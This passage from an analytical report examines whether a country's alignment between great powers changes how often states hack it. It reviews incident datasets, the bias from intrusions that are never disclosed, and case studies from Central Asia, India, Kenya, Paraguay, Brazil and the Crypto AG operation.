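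There are reasons to use it cautiously. The sanctions database codes China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, although the United States had controls on exports to China long before that. Yoo and Lee also describe how North Korean espionage surged after the UN tightened its controls on dual-use goods in 2013, and the stolen material included blueprints for the F-15 fighter. Sanctions may have given North Korea a reason to steal, but the UN's resolutions applied to every member state, so they don't explain why it kept concentrating on South Korea.

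The result for similar industries was weaker than Akoto's. Each extra point of difference in economic complexity was associated with about 26% less espionage, but the estimate was not statistically significant. With EuRepoC's data, which include non-state hackers, the reduction was 21% and statistically significant. Companies that steal from competitors may explain part of the pattern.

Rivalry had by far the largest effect. Strategic rivals spied on each other about 139 times as often as other pairs with the same sanctions, extent of connections and political systems. Much of this gap must come from how DCID was built, since its makers looked only at rivals. The figure fell to about 23 times with EuRepoC's incidents. EuRepoC also added later years and non-state hackers, so DCID's rivals-only design may not explain the whole drop, but an analyst should prefer the lower figure.

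Each espionage incident recorded in one year was also associated with about 34% more the next year. Riedel and Runge (2025) explore the same kind of dependence over time in EuRepoC's data as a basis for forecasting attacks on states. If a country has a reasonable record of past incidents, that record is probably a better starting point for estimating its exposure than its bloc's average.

### Political systems and wealth

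In *Democracy and cyberconflict*, Hunter, Albert and colleagues (2022) used the Council on Foreign Relations' list of state-sponsored attacks to study 143 states from 2005 to 2013. They found that democratic institutions made states less likely to start such attacks.

Klovak's master's thesis at the Kyiv School of Economics, *How Does the Size of the State's Winning Coalition Affect Its Behaviour* (2026), replaces the division between democracies and autocracies with a finer measure, the size of a leader's winning coalition. This is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power, which may be a few generals or half the electorate. An existing index scores its size from 0 to 1, and Klovak combined that index with DCID's incidents for 174 countries. The main model covers 2007 to 2014 and leaves out pairs of countries that were fighting each other, along with a handful of retaliatory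 operations, which leaves 145 incidents.

Klovak's method distinguishes two reasons why a pair of states may have no recorded hacking in a given year. In some pairs, an attack was never plausible, for example because the attacker lacks the skill or has no quarrel with the victim. In others, an attack was plausible but none was recorded. The model estimates the first group separately, then estimates how often attacks occur in the remaining pairs.

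A state with a democracy score of 0.25 carried out about four times as many unprovoked operations as a state with a score of 0.75 against the same victim, given equal wealth and power. The result also held in the Council on Foreign Relations' data. But it was no longer statistically significant when Klovak removed China, Russia and Iran from DCID, so much of it depends on a few very active governments. Both studies also rely on public reports of hacking, which seldom include Western governments' operations. Democracies may hack less than autocracies, but the data probably exaggerate the gap.

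The victim's political system made no detectable difference in any of Klovak's seven main models. In the main model, doubling a country's income per person was associated with about 46% more operations against it (the standard error allows 22% to 75%). The effect of income was positive in all seven models, though in two it was too small to separate from chance. Klovak also found that the victim's overall national power mattered, but the direction of its effect varied between models.

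Differences in wealth can distort comparisons between allies and uncommitted countries. If an American ally is four times as rich per person as an uncommitted neighbour, Klovak's estimate implies slightly more than twice as many recorded operations against the ally, even if alignment has no effect. Some of that gap may arise because richer countries are better at noticing intruders.

The thesis also shows how little data there is. Of the 235,864 combinations of attacker, victim and year in the main model, only 79 contain an incident, and only 11 countries appear as attackers. Over the longer period from 2007 to 2020, DCID lists 30 victims, and four attacker-victim pairs account for almost 40% of the incidents. Klovak entered zero for the 144 countries with no recorded incident. This avoids studying only the states that fight, but it treats countries that nobody examined as if they had not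 been hacked. Many uncommitted countries would be among those not examined.

### Ten years of threat reports

Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, start from technical reports rather than from rival countries. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group that stays hidden in a target's network for a long time, usually on behalf of a state. The researchers collected 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023 and used a language model to extract who had attacked whom. In about 120 reports that they checked by hand, 88% of the victim countries the model listed were correct, and it found 86% of the countries named. Only 886 of the 1,509 reports yielded a victim country.

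The reports named victims in 154 countries, about 80% of the world's states, so unaligned countries are clearly targeted too. The ten countries with the most incidents were, in order, the United States, India, South Korea, Japan, Russia, China, Britain, Ukraine, Germany and Türkiye. Three of these are great powers, five are treaty allies of the United States, and Ukraine was fighting Russia for much of the period. India, in second place, is the only one that belongs to no bloc.

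India's place among the most targeted countries is a reason to doubt that non-alignment protects a country, but it is weak evidence about the effect of alignment itself, because India is also very large and has two hostile neighbours. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues count incidents without adjusting for population, wealth or rivalry, which is reasonable in a survey of trends. Their totals also vary with the number of reports collected. Incidents against the top ten countries fell from 157 in 2020 to 67 in 2023, while the number of reports fell from 207 to 74. They acknowledge that reports from recent years seem less complete.

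### Sorting countries by bloc

*A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2025) sorts the attackers and victims in three incident databases into NATO, BRICS and "Other". BRICS members were the dominant origin of attacks outside the energy sector in all three databases. Attacks on the energy sector were more likely than other attacks to come from "Other" or NATO countries, depending on the database.

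The categories are too crude to test whether alignment matters. BRICS groups India and Brazil with China, Russia and Iran, so the result for the group mostly describes its most active hackers. "Other" includes Japan and South Korea, which have defence treaties with the United States, alongside Switzerland, Vietnam and North Korea. Sánchez and colleagues also applied the January 2025 membership lists to every year, so a 2015 attack on Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, would count as an attack on a NATO country.

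None of these published studies isolates the effect of alignment on targeting. Akoto studied products, Klovak and Hunter and colleagues studied political systems, and the survey of threat reports did not separate causes. Kostyuk found that alliances affect whether countries build military cyber forces, which is a different question from whether anyone attacks them.

Yoo and Lee came closest to testing whether alignment affects hacking, though only incidentally. Their method needs variables that influence espionage only through sanctions, and they used agreement in UN votes as one of them. This assumes that a country's closeness to another has no direct influence on whether the other hacks it. They checked for any remaining link with espionage among pairs of countries where the variable could not have affected sanctions. After that check they stopped using democracy in this way but kept UN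 votes, which weakly suggests that voting alignment has little direct effect. However, their data are built on rival states, and their espionage results include no estimate for votes.

Alignment is hard to study with these datasets partly because it involves three countries and the datasets list only two at a time. Whether China hacks the Philippines may depend on how close the Philippines is to the United States, but a row for China and the Philippines leaves that out unless a researcher adds it. A proper test would use more than one measure of how closely each victim is aligned with the attacker and with the attacker's main rival. It would also adjust for wealth, industrial similarity, sanctions, armed conflict and past hacking. EuRepoC's dataset has enough incidents to make this test worth trying. The test would still need to correct for incidents that never become public, and nobody has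 a good way to do that.

### Intrusions that never become public

Suppose hackers break into an American ally 100 times and an uncommitted country 100 times. The ally has good security teams, organizations that hire large security companies, and a government that often discloses intrusions, so 60 of its intrusions become public. Only 10 become public in the uncommitted country. A database of public incidents would show six attacks on the ally for every one on the uncommitted country, although hackers broke into both equally often.

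An analyst who knew what share of each country's intrusions became public could correct the error by dividing each country's count by its share. Suppose a database lists 30 intrusions for the ally and 10 for the uncommitted country. If 60% of the ally's intrusions are public, its real number is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The uncommitted country's real number is 10 divided by its own share, which nobody has measured.

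| Share of the uncommitted country's intrusions that become public | Real number | Compared with the ally's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | Four times as many |
| 10% | 100 | Twice as many |
| 20% | 50 | The same |
| 40% | 25 | Half as many |

Counts from these databases can't show whether allies or uncommitted countries are hacked more, even when one count is three times the other, because a plausible change in one unknown can reverse the conclusion.

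Hidden intrusions also differ in kind from public ones. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, measured how long it took for attacks to become public when they were carried out by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He found that the delay depended on who the attacker was and what the attack did. He argues that attacks that never surface probably resemble those that surfaced last, which would make them least likely to be the work of non-state hackers or attempts to knock a service offline. The record is probably thinnest on state espionage, which an uncommitted country has most reason to expect from both sides.

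Uneven disclosure could greatly distort the overall picture. If nine in ten disruptive or damaging attacks became public but only three in ten espionage operations did (both rates are invented for illustration), the 61% share of espionage in DCID would correspond to a real share of about 82%. Oppenheimer studied five rich countries with capable intelligence services, and delays may well be longer in Indonesia or Brazil.

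Commercial incentives add to the gap. *A Tale of Two Cybers* describes how security companies examine only some threats and report on only some of those. They give priority to sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglect civil society groups that can't pay for expensive protection. A poorly funded ministry in a small country is in much the same position. Press attention is uneven too. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* describes one operation that produced more than 2,000 news stories and another that produced far fewer, and DCID can include an incident only if at least one article covers it. Governments don't fill the gap either. According to Open Forum's *Fighting cyber-crime and state espionage*, only American and European authorities have published assessments of economic cyber-espionage, and even those were more than five years old.

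The attacker's identity affects what gets reported as much as the victim's location does. In published reports, Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States and 2 American campaigns against China. Some of the imbalance is surely real, but a large part of the collection comes from Western companies and agencies, and Western companies rarely report Western operations. The monthly summaries from China's computer emergency centre can't fill this gap because, as Sánchez and colleagues note, they distinguish only between "national" and "cross-border" incidents.

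DCID has a similar problem. The US Army Cyber Command and the Naval Postgraduate School collaborated on version 2.0, and its makers accept that they can't remove the resulting bias, though they point out that it includes more American operations than other collections. Klovak still found important gaps. One is Regin, an espionage operation that the Council on Foreign Relations' list attributes to Britain and the United States and dates to 2014. Its targets included Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, all uncommitted, and the NATO allies Germany and Belgium. Klovak also found none of the same list's French operations against NATO partners or Spanish operations against EU governments in DCID.

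When Western operations come to light, it can be years after they began. The longest campaign that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues could date ran from June 2011 to April 2016 and targeted government and research bodies in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and Italy. They list the suspected attacker as American. About half of the campaigns they could date lasted 137 days or less.

This matters most for the prediction that staying uncommitted draws spies from both sides. If China and the United States each broke into an uncommitted country's ministries 20 times, and one in four Chinese intrusions became public but only one in fifty American ones, an analyst would find about five Chinese intrusions and probably no American ones. Only China would appear to be targeting the country, and its cabinet might take that as a reason to move closer to Washington.

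## Campaigns against countries between the blocs

Reports on single campaigns contain detail about what the hackers wanted, though neither these reports nor counts of public incidents can show whether states hack uncommitted countries more often than allies. A security company that has examined an intruder's tools usually knows which offices the intruder targeted, and sometimes which files they copied. From this an analyst can infer a motive and judge whether a change of alignment would strengthen or weaken it.

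### Reading a report for motive

Analysts start with the victims, and the specific office targeted is a better clue to the hackers' purpose than the country. Hackers who break into a trade ministry during tariff talks probably want its negotiating position, while those who break into a grid operator and copy nothing may want to be able to cut the power later. Reports often mix confirmed victims with intended ones, because researchers find many lures (fake letters and documents sent to trick officials) without finding the computers they infected. A lure written for a ministry is evidence of hackers' interest in it, but doesn't prove that anyone got in.

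Stolen files are better evidence of motive, but few reports describe them. The victim may not know what the hackers took, and a security company is unlikely to publish details that a customer wants to keep private.

The analyst also checks what the government was negotiating at the time, but it is easy to read too much into timing. Suppose a foreign ministry holds ten important meetings a year, evenly spaced, and the analyst treats any intrusion within two weeks before or after a meeting as connected with it. Those periods cover 40 of the year's 52 weeks, so an intrusion on a random date would look connected about three times in four. The connection is much more convincing when the stolen files concern the subject of the talks.

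Finally, the analyst notes who made the attribution, how confident they were and how specific it was. Many reports call a group "China-nexus", which means only that it has some link with China. The group might be an intelligence agency, a contractor, or hackers who share tools with either.

### SilkParasite

In late 2025, researchers at the Romanian security company Bitdefender noticed a suspicious infection at a Central Asian government body involved in economic decisions. After months of searching, they found seven families of spying software, five of them previously unknown, and an operation that had been running for most of a year. *SilkParasite* (Zugec 2026) is Bitdefender's summary of the investigation.

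The hackers wrote lures for government offices in all five Central Asian states: Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Several of the lures imitated ministries, including Uzbekistan's interior ministry. Georgia is the sixth country, because Bitdefender searched a public website for sharing malicious files and found a lure addressed to a Georgian government body.

The most widely used of the seven tools left about 65 records of infection, most of them in Asia. Zugec treats this as an upper limit on the number of infected computers because one computer could produce more than one record. Bitdefender has confirmed a break-in at only one institution, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Central Asian Government Agencies Targeted in New Cyberespionage Campaign* (2026), and has not disclosed which one or whether the hackers took any data. The small numbers are consistent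 with a competent operation, because spies who want one ministry's papers gain little from infecting thousands of other computers, and each extra infection makes discovery more likely.

Bitdefender's theory is that Russia has lost influence in Central Asia and the South Caucasus since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, that China has filled the gap with trade and investment, and that Beijing wants to know what the officials who manage those economic ties are thinking. The confirmed victim fits this theory well, but there is only one. Russia's loss of influence may have increased Chinese spying in the region, but it didn't start it. *China and Russiaʼs Competition for Central Asia*, by the American security company Recorded Future, describes RedFoxtrot, a group that had targeted governments, defence bodies and telecoms companies there since at least 2014. The company links RedFoxtrot to a Chinese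 military unit based in Ürümqi, partly through procurement records.

Other findings suggest that the hackers' interest goes beyond economic ministries. In May 2026 Bitdefender reported that FamousSparrow, a group whose main tool is closely related to one of SilkParasite's, had targeted Azerbaijan's oil and gas industry. *SilkParasite Infrastructure*, a follow-up by the security company Hunt.io, links related servers to energy, government and telecoms targets in Central Asia.

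Bitdefender attributes the campaign to China with medium confidence and names no group or agency. Talos, the research arm of the American network company Cisco, had already linked one of the seven tools to a group based in China. Some internet addresses belonged to China Unicom, a state-owned operator. Bitdefender inferred from 37 time-stamped commands that the operators worked in China's time zone, which Singapore and Perth share. The choice of victims fits China's interests, but it would fit Russia's too. Zugec accepts that Chinese groups share tools and that internet addresses are circumstantial evidence. The Record attributed the campaign to China without qualification in its headline, *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*.

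AI played a limited part. Zugec believes, again with medium confidence, that skilled people built the software and used AI to work faster. The evidence in the code is leftover tests and unreplaced placeholder values, which a hurried human programmer could also leave behind. The evidence is clearer in two of the lures, a fake platform for regional energy cooperation and a fake advertisement for computing capacity, which AI evidently produced. They looked crude, and Zugec suspects the hackers made them that way on purpose, so that they would blend in with the poor AI-generated material officials already receive. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* warns that this use of AI could make attribution harder. Analysts group intrusions partly by similarities in the code, and AI makes it easier to write tools that don't resemble earlier ones.

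Bitdefender mostly sees its own customers' computers, and it may have few customers in Central Asian governments. The hackers had prepared for antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company whose products are common there, so Kaspersky probably sees more of the region. Kaspersky (2026) described a campaign, active since January 2025, that targeted government, healthcare and research bodies across Central Asia and Syria with software tailored to each victim's machine.

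### Two great powers in the same offices

Russia spies on the same governments, including its own treaty allies. Recorded Future's *Russia-Aligned TAG-110 Targets Asia and Europe with HATVIBE and CHERRYSPY* (2024) identified 62 victims of one Russia-aligned group across eleven countries in little more than a month. Most were in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan. The victims included Uzbekistan's national human rights centre and a security subsidiary of Kazakhstan's state oil company. A few were in China and India, which have good relations with Moscow.

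Three of the five Central Asian states belong to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led defence pact. Uzbekistan left it in 2012. The UN has recognised Turkmenistan as officially neutral since 1995.

| Country | Formal position towards Russia | China-linked SilkParasite | Russia-aligned TAG-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Member of the defence pact | Lures | Among the four with most victims |
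| Kyrgyzstan | Member of the defence pact | Lures | Among the four with most victims |
| Tajikistan | Member of the defence pact | Lures | Among the four with most victims |
| Turkmenistan | Neutral | Lures | Among the four with most victims |
| Uzbekistan | Left the pact in 2012 | Lures | A few victims |

Neither neutrality nor a Russian security guarantee kept Russian or Chinese hackers away. Recorded Future found fewer victims of TAG-110 in Uzbekistan than in its neighbours, but the data cover only one group over about a month, so the difference could easily be due to chance or to a gap in what Recorded Future could observe.

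Recorded Future thinks TAG-110 was gathering intelligence to help Russia's war effort and to follow politics in neighbouring countries, whose relations with Moscow had suffered. In a related campaign, the French security company Sekoia found eleven lures that were apparently genuine Kazakh diplomatic documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Malware Campaign Hits Central Asian Diplomatic Files* reports that the documents dated from 2021 to October 2024 and that some came from Kyrgyzstan's defence ministry. If they were genuine, they were probably stolen in an earlier break-in. According to Dark Reading, Kazakhstan backs Ukraine's territorial integrity but has not condemned the invasion outright, so Moscow has good reason to want to know what Kazakh diplomats say in private. Recorded Future's *Russia-Aligned TAG-110 Targets Tajikistan with Macro-Enabled Word Documents* (2025) describes how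 the group targeted Tajikistan in early 2025 with documents imitating its government's own, which the company could not authenticate.

The group's link to a particular Russian agency is less certain than its link to Russia. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributes it with moderate confidence to APT28, a unit of the GRU. The team knows Russian hacking unusually well, but it works for a government at war with Russia. In 2024, Recorded Future could not confirm the attribution and noted only that the two groups had similar interests.

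Recorded Future has found Chinese and Russian campaigns against many of the same Central Asian organisations. It also saw more traffic between hacked computers in Kazakhstan and servers probably run by the Chinese state during high-level Kazakh-Russian meetings and negotiations over projects in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. This would be stronger evidence of motive with a count of the increases that coincided with no such event. China and Russia are partners against the United States, but they compete in Central Asia, and a leaked document from 2025 shows that the FSB's counterintelligence officers treat China as a serious threat. These findings support the prediction that countries that hedge between powers attract spies from both sides, although Russia's formal allies attracted them too.

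A smaller state may also be involved. Cisco Talos and Recorded Future have jointly tracked a group that targeted or showed interest in government bodies in nine former Soviet states, and they link it to Kazakhstan with medium confidence. *Break the silence* (Shen, 2026) bases this attribution on the language in the group's files, its working hours, where it tested its software and which countries interested it. Other companies, including the Russian firms Kaspersky and BI.ZONE, have reported overlapping activity under at least five other names.

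The group targeted a Tajik government body soon after treaty talks with Kazakhstan in March 2026, and a Belarusian one before a bilateral meeting in April. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected Kazakhstan-linked hackers target governments across former Soviet states*, reports that the researchers warned that the timing doesn't establish what the hackers wanted. Better evidence of their aims came a month later, when CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, found a server that the hackers had left exposed, with more than a dozen gigabytes of data. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that they had used one railway employee's login to reach the system through which Tajik ministries exchange official letters. They took thousands of documents that the defence ministry had sent or handled in 2026, some with the help of an AI agent.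 The theft clearly served espionage, but CloudSEK has not established any connection to the Kazakh government.

### India

India buys Russian weapons, trains with American forces and trades heavily with China, a policy often called "multi-alignment" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The most active known hackers targeting India come from China and Pakistan, both of which have border disputes with it.

Sekoia's *A Glimpse Into The India-China Cyber Espionage Landscape* puts India's trade with China at $155.6 billion in 2025 and argues that the two countries pursue their rivalry partly through cyber operations because neither wants a war. After the deadly border clashes of 2020, Recorded Future's *China-linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* described intrusions at ten Indian power organisations, including four of the five regional centres that balance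 the grid. Because these centres hold little of commercial value, Recorded Future was concerned that the hackers were securing access for later use. Press reports linked the campaign to an October 2020 blackout in Mumbai, but Recorded Future could not confirm this, and India's power minister blamed human error.

In July 2026, the security company Acronis was tracking two simultaneous espionage campaigns by Mustang Panda, a Chinese group (Combs, 2026, *Mustang Panda cyber campaign aims at India*).

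Pakistan's best-known hacking group, APT36, has spied on Indian officials and soldiers for years. In March 2026 Bitdefender found it using AI to write large amounts of poor-quality software. Hacking also rose during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The police cyber unit of Maharashtra, an Indian state, counted about 1.5 million attacks, of which only 150 succeeded. Most must have been trivial, so the total is a very poor measure of harm. *From Missiles to Malware* (Taiwan Insight, 2025) reports that India also faced a propaganda campaign and asked the social network X to block more than 8,000 accounts.

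Countries friendly to India also spy on it, though apparently with more restraint. In December 2024 Microsoft reported that Secret Blizzard, a group belonging to Russia's FSB, had taken over servers used by Pakistani hackers. The group used this access to enter Afghan government networks, but for Indian targets it mostly stayed on the Pakistani servers, where it could read files already stolen from Indian military bodies. Microsoft suggested that Moscow might have held back in India for political reasons, but said that different FSB offices might cover the two countries or that its own view might be incomplete. According to American documents that the Guardian published in 2013, India ranked fifth among the countries from which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected the most internet data. The NSA collected 6.3 billion records from India in one month, though this figure doesn't measure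 how often it broke into Indian systems.

Attributing these campaigns by the tools used can be misleading. CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) reports an Indian government warning about automated break-ins at financial firms. The tools had Chinese links but were publicly available, so anyone could have used them.

Pakistan shows that a close partnership doesn't prevent spying either. China is its main arms supplier, yet researchers at the American company SentinelOne found suspected Chinese and Indian hackers in the systems of several Pakistani police forces. The activity ran from February 2024 to April 2026 and reached servers with criminal and biometric records, hotel registrations and personnel files, according to SC Media's *China and India-linked threat actors target Pakistani law enforcement* (2026). China's embassy in Washington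 replied that China opposes all cyberattacks, according to The Express Tribune's *China, India-linked hacking groups targeted Pakistani law enforcement, report says* (2026). India has an obvious interest in a rival's police. China's interest may be the safety of its own citizens, since militants have repeatedly killed Chinese workers in Pakistan, including in Balochistan, where one of the hacked police forces operates.

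### Southeast Asia

Unit 42 found three clusters of espionage activity running in parallel inside one Southeast Asian government organisation. An incident database might count this as one intrusion or three. The clusters could be the work of competing agencies, contractors with different assignments, or teams that share the work. If they serve different customers rather than one, the victim faces more than a single motive, and each customer would need its own reason to stop.

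Sophos, a British security company, reported a similar case in 2024, also with three clusters inside a government body in the region. Its researchers thought the groups were working for Chinese state interests, perhaps under one coordinator. The hackers had collected military documents about strategy in the South China Sea. Beijing claims most of that sea and several of its neighbours dispute the claim, which makes the motive convincing. A government in such a dispute would attract Chinese spies whether it was an American ally, like the Philippines, or a hedger, like Vietnam.

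Some campaigns in the region have less obvious aims. Poireault (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Strike Asian CNI with New Backdoor*, reports that a China-linked group targeted critical infrastructure in Southeast Asia, which could be espionage or pre-positioning for a later attack. In October 2026, researchers were still uncovering Chinese campaigns against several Asian governments, as Greig (2026) reports in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*.

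### Kenya's debt

In May 2023 Reuters reported that Chinese hackers had spent about three years targeting eight Kenyan ministries and departments, including the president's office. Kenya had borrowed heavily from China for projects such as the Mombasa-Nairobi railway, and China held roughly a sixth of Kenya's external debt. By the time the hacking began, Kenya was finding the repayments harder to manage. Two of Reuters' sources thought the hackers wanted, at least in part, to learn about that debt.

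The debt motive is plausible because a creditor who knows what a borrower can afford, and whom it plans to pay first, has an advantage in any renegotiation. The evidence for this motive is weaker. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, a defence contractor's private research and its own analysis of technical data, and could not determine what the hackers obtained. The targets also included ministries with little to do with debt. Kenya's presidency said that hackers from China, America and Europe had all tried to get in and that none had succeeded, while China's embassy called the report baseless. Both governments had reasons to deny it; Kenya, for example, still needed Chinese loans.

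Reuters identified the hackers as BackdoorDiplomacy. According to Cisco Talos, the group has been active since at least 2017 and mainly targets foreign ministries and telecoms companies across Africa, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Because it targets so many regions, it would probably have spied on Kenya even without the debt, though the debt may have affected which ministries it chose and how long it stayed.

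Kenya is also a close security partner of the United States. The motive for hacking it came from a loan, and closer ties with Washington would not have removed that motive.

### Latin America and spying from the West

Paraguay is the only country in South America that recognises Taiwan instead of Beijing. In November 2024 the American embassy and Paraguay's government announced that a joint review had found Flax Typhoon, a Chinese group, inside Paraguayan government networks. Paraguay's ties to Taiwan are an obvious motive, but the two governments published little about what the hackers had read. The discovery depended on American help, so a neighbour without it might have had the same intruder and not known.

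A few months later, in March 2025, the Brazilian news site UOL reported that Brazil's intelligence agency had also broken into Paraguayan government systems, to learn Paraguay's position on the price of electricity from Itaipu, the dam the two countries share. Brazil's government admitted the operation but said that the previous administration had authorised it in 2022 and that the agency's new leadership had stopped it in March 2023. Paraguay suspended talks on the price and recalled its ambassador. The motive is among the clearest on record because the spying reportedly targeted a specific negotiation and Brazil's government confirmed the operation.

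On 1 September 2013 the Brazilian television programme Fantástico, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had intercepted the communications of President Dilma Rousseff and her advisers. The documents also covered Enrique Peña Nieto of Mexico while he was a presidential candidate. A week later the programme reported that Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, appeared as a target in NSA training material. Brazil was about to auction the rights to Libra, its largest oil field, so many Brazilians concluded that the Americans wanted to help their own companies. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that the United States collected economic information but didn't steal trade secrets for American firms.

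The Petrobras slides named the company but did not show whether the NSA had copied any of its data, so they can't settle that dispute. The interception of the president is better documented. In 2015 WikiLeaks published a list of 29 Brazilian government telephone numbers that the NSA had selected, including those of officials responsible for economic policy. Canada, a middle power with large mining companies, also spied on Brazil. Fantástico reported in October 2013 that Canada's signals intelligence agency had mapped communications at Brazil's mines and energy ministry.

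After its spying on Brazil was exposed, the United States lost a state visit by Rousseff, faced a UN resolution on privacy that Brazil and Germany proposed in November 2013, and probably lost a fighter sale. In December Brazil chose Sweden's Gripen over Boeing's fighter for a $4.5 billion order, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances. A hedging country can respond to American spying in this way because it has other suppliers.

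The CIA and West German intelligence spied on governments between the blocs for much longer through rigged Crypto AG machines. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published an account based on the CIA's internal history, which called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". The two agencies secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million and had engineers design ciphers that looked secure but that the agencies could break. Buyers included India, Indonesia, Egypt and Yugoslavia, all prominent in the Non-Aligned Movement, as well as Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Turkey also bought the machines.

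By the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers read came from these machines. The Americans read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David peace talks, and they passed Argentine military messages to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War. Egypt was by then a friend of the United States, and Argentina was a formal ally under a treaty covering the Americas.

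Crypto AG's customers tried to avoid dependence on either superpower by buying from a neutral country. Nothing in their networks would have revealed the problem. An uncommitted country that buys security equipment from another therefore still needs to know who owns the supplier and to be able to test the equipment. China and the Soviet Union never bought the machines because they distrusted the company. The operation became public through a leaked history two years after it ended, and it would not appear in any dataset of intrusions.

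### Compared with an ally and a country at war

Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, also faces constant espionage. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's incident response centre, describes APT28 collecting intelligence from governments across Europe as well as from Ukraine. Poland has also faced destructive attacks. On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged equipment but did not interrupt heat or electricity. Poland's national response team linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's FSB, while the Slovak security company ESET attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a unit of Russia's GRU.

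Ukraine has faced both disruptive attacks and espionage. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, and a December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, left about 24 million subscribers without service. Hackers have also spied on Ukraine's army and ministries throughout this period.

Nearly all the campaigns described above against countries between the blocs are espionage. The main exceptions are the intrusions into India's power grid, where pre-positioning is the likelier explanation, and the attacks during India's fighting with Pakistan. Disruptive attacks are probably rarer, not just less reported, because a government can hide a stolen document much more easily than a blackout. Disruption seems to depend more on active hostility than on bloc membership. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American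 officials blamed Iran. Saudi Arabia, whose chief rival was Iran, had no defence treaty with the United States.

The numbers are much harder to compare, because each counts something different.

| Case | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SilkParasite | About 65 | Infection records for one tool, some possibly from the same computer |
| TAG-110, summer 2024 | 62 | Victims in eleven countries in contact with the group's servers |
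| Kenya, about three years | 8 | Ministries and departments targeted |
| India, May 2025 | 1.5 million | Attempts, of which 150 succeeded |
| Ukraine, 2024 | 4,315 | Incidents recorded by the national response team |

Ukraine almost certainly faces far more hacking than Kenya, but dividing one of these numbers by another doesn't show how much more. The cases also don't show how often states hack uncommitted countries. Measuring that would require an equally thorough search of every such country, including those where nothing happened, and these cases are here because somebody found an intrusion and published it. Twenty more Chinese campaigns in Southeast Asia would make the motive clearer, but they wouldn't show whether a typical hedging country suffers more hacking than a typical ally.

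Regular totals from one company avoid some of this selection, but they count only the activity that company detects. *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) reports that the China-linked activity seen by the security company Trellix fell by 41.4% between April and September 2026. The drop may reflect a change in Beijing's priorities, but the hackers may also have become harder to detect or moved to countries where Trellix has few customers. In either of the last two cases, an uncommitted country could face more Chinese hacking while the published total fell.

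## Whether attacks follow a diplomatic move

Allies of a great power usually differ from uncommitted countries in wealth, neighbours and old disputes as well as in alignment. When a country changes its alignment, the others stay the same, so comparing the attacks on it before and after the change is the closest analysts can get to an experiment.

### Counting before and after

The analyst must first date the diplomatic move, which can be difficult. Finland applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022 and became a member on 4 April 2023, but its leaders had discussed joining before they applied. A foreign intelligence service may learn of a decision months before the public does.

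The analyst then counts incidents in equal periods before and after the date, and does the same for a similar country that made no such move. The second country gives an idea of what would have happened anyway, since hacking may be rising everywhere. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The invented figures below are for a country that announces a defence agreement after three months of deliberation, and for a neighbour that signs nothing.

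| Period | Country that signs | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Nine quiet months | 9 incidents (1 a month) | 9 incidents (1 a month) |
| Three months of deliberation | 15 (5 a month) | 3 (1 a month) |
| Twelve months after the announcement | 24 (2 a month) | 18 (1.5 a month) |

Comparing the year before the announcement with the year after is misleading here, because spies stepped up their intrusions while the cabinet was deciding, which inflated the "before" figure. The country that signs has 24 incidents in both years, while its neighbour goes from 12 to 18. If the first country's count had grown as fast as its neighbour's, it would have reached 36, so the agreement wrongly appears to have cut hacking by a third.

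Compared with the quiet nine months, the country's monthly count of incidents doubled after the announcement, while its neighbour's rose by half. The agreement therefore increased hacking by roughly a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). During the deliberation, the country had five times as many incidents as its neighbour.

A rise in recorded attacks after a diplomatic move may not be a result of the move. The country may be detecting and reporting more intrusions than before. Other events may fall in the same months, and since February 2022 almost every European country's moves have coincided with the war in Ukraine. A neighbouring country may not be a fair comparison either. Finland and Sweden applied to NATO on the same day, so neither can serve as the other's example of a country that didn't move.

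### The campaign in 37 countries

In February 2026 Unit 42 published an unusually detailed timeline of the activity of one espionage group, which it had been tracking since early 2025. Within a year the group had broken into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries, including five national police or border agencies, three finance ministries and one country's parliament. In November and December 2025 it also scanned government systems in 155 countries from outside. Unit 42 compared the timing of this activity with political events in each country.

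| Country | Event | Activity |
|---|---|---|
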